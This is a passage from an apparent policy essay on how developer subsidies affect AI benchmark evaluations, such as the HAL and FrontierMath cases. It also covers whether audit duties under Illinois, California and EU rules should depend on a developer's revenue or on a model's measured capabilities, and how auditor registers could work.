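That arrangement shows how a subsidy can influence a comparison without anyone changing a score. HAL ran OpenAI's models on all nine benchmarks but left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of one because the runs would have cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed the credits and the omission, and nothing suggests that they favoured OpenAI. Opus was also by far the most expensive model per token. Still, if only one developer pays for its tests, a group with little money will learn more about that developer's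 models.

A subsidy can also limit what an evaluator tells the public. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, an earlier mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known the details. Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more transparent.

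OpenAI also received many of the problems and their solutions. It had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest part of the benchmark, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%). This gives no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the score, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small effect.

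Dependence is harder to check when a developer can decide each year whether to renew the credits, because an evaluator may avoid a harsh conclusion without being threatened. It would be safer for several developers to pay into one fund that an independent body distributes, and for none of them to be able to withdraw money after a bad result. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on results for the same reason. Even $10 million would pay for about 30 repetitions of HAL with eight attempts per task.

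### Duties that depend on size

Governments can also make developers pay for strict tests by requiring them, but then have to decide which companies to exempt. From 2028, Illinois's audit law requires audits only of developers with over $500 million in revenue. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses the same figure for its strictest duties, but combines it with a threshold for the computing used in training. The EU Code of Practice makes smaller concessions, such as letting small developers submit less detailed reports.

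The case for exempting small developers is that much of an audit's cost is the same whatever the company's size. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million and 20% of the revenue of one with $5 million. The small developer might abandon its model or sell itself to a larger company, leaving fewer competitors and fewer independent sources of expertise. Revenue is also easy to verify, whereas regulators and developers may disagree about how dangerous a model is.

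The objection is that risk does not depend on a developer's revenue. Artex reached criminal and state-linked attackers although its anonymous developer gave it away. A model can also be dangerous without earning much. Reflection's Beam came close to the best model on the Virology Capabilities Test, and answering a virologist's question is just as dangerous however many paying customers the developer has. Revenue also tends to come after a release, so a new company with rich investors could publish a highly capable model before any duty applied to it. If the model were open-weight, the company could not recall it after an audit the following year.

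Supporters of the threshold can reply that training the most capable models is expensive, so most of the companies that develop them will be large. This is probably true of the very best models, but models a few months behind can still help an attacker and may come from smaller companies.

A better rule would use a model's capabilities to decide whether it needs a full audit. Every developer of a general-purpose model above some level of computing could run a short set of standard tests, and only models above a set score would need an outside audit. At AISI's prices, a cyber test of this kind would cost a few thousand dollars. Without a generous token limit and the hardest tasks, the tests would exempt the models that most need an audit. A public fund could pay for the audit if a small developer's model exceeded the set score.

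More audits will also require more auditors. A public register, which California has chosen, can help small developers find an auditor and help new testing firms get noticed. Its value as evidence of quality depends on what applicants must prove. If anyone can register by filling in a form, a customer learns only that the firm exists. If registration requires years of audits of leading models, it will protect the firms that already have that work. A practical test could have applicants examine a model with known faults and record in the register how many they find. This would let a three-person firm qualify on skill.
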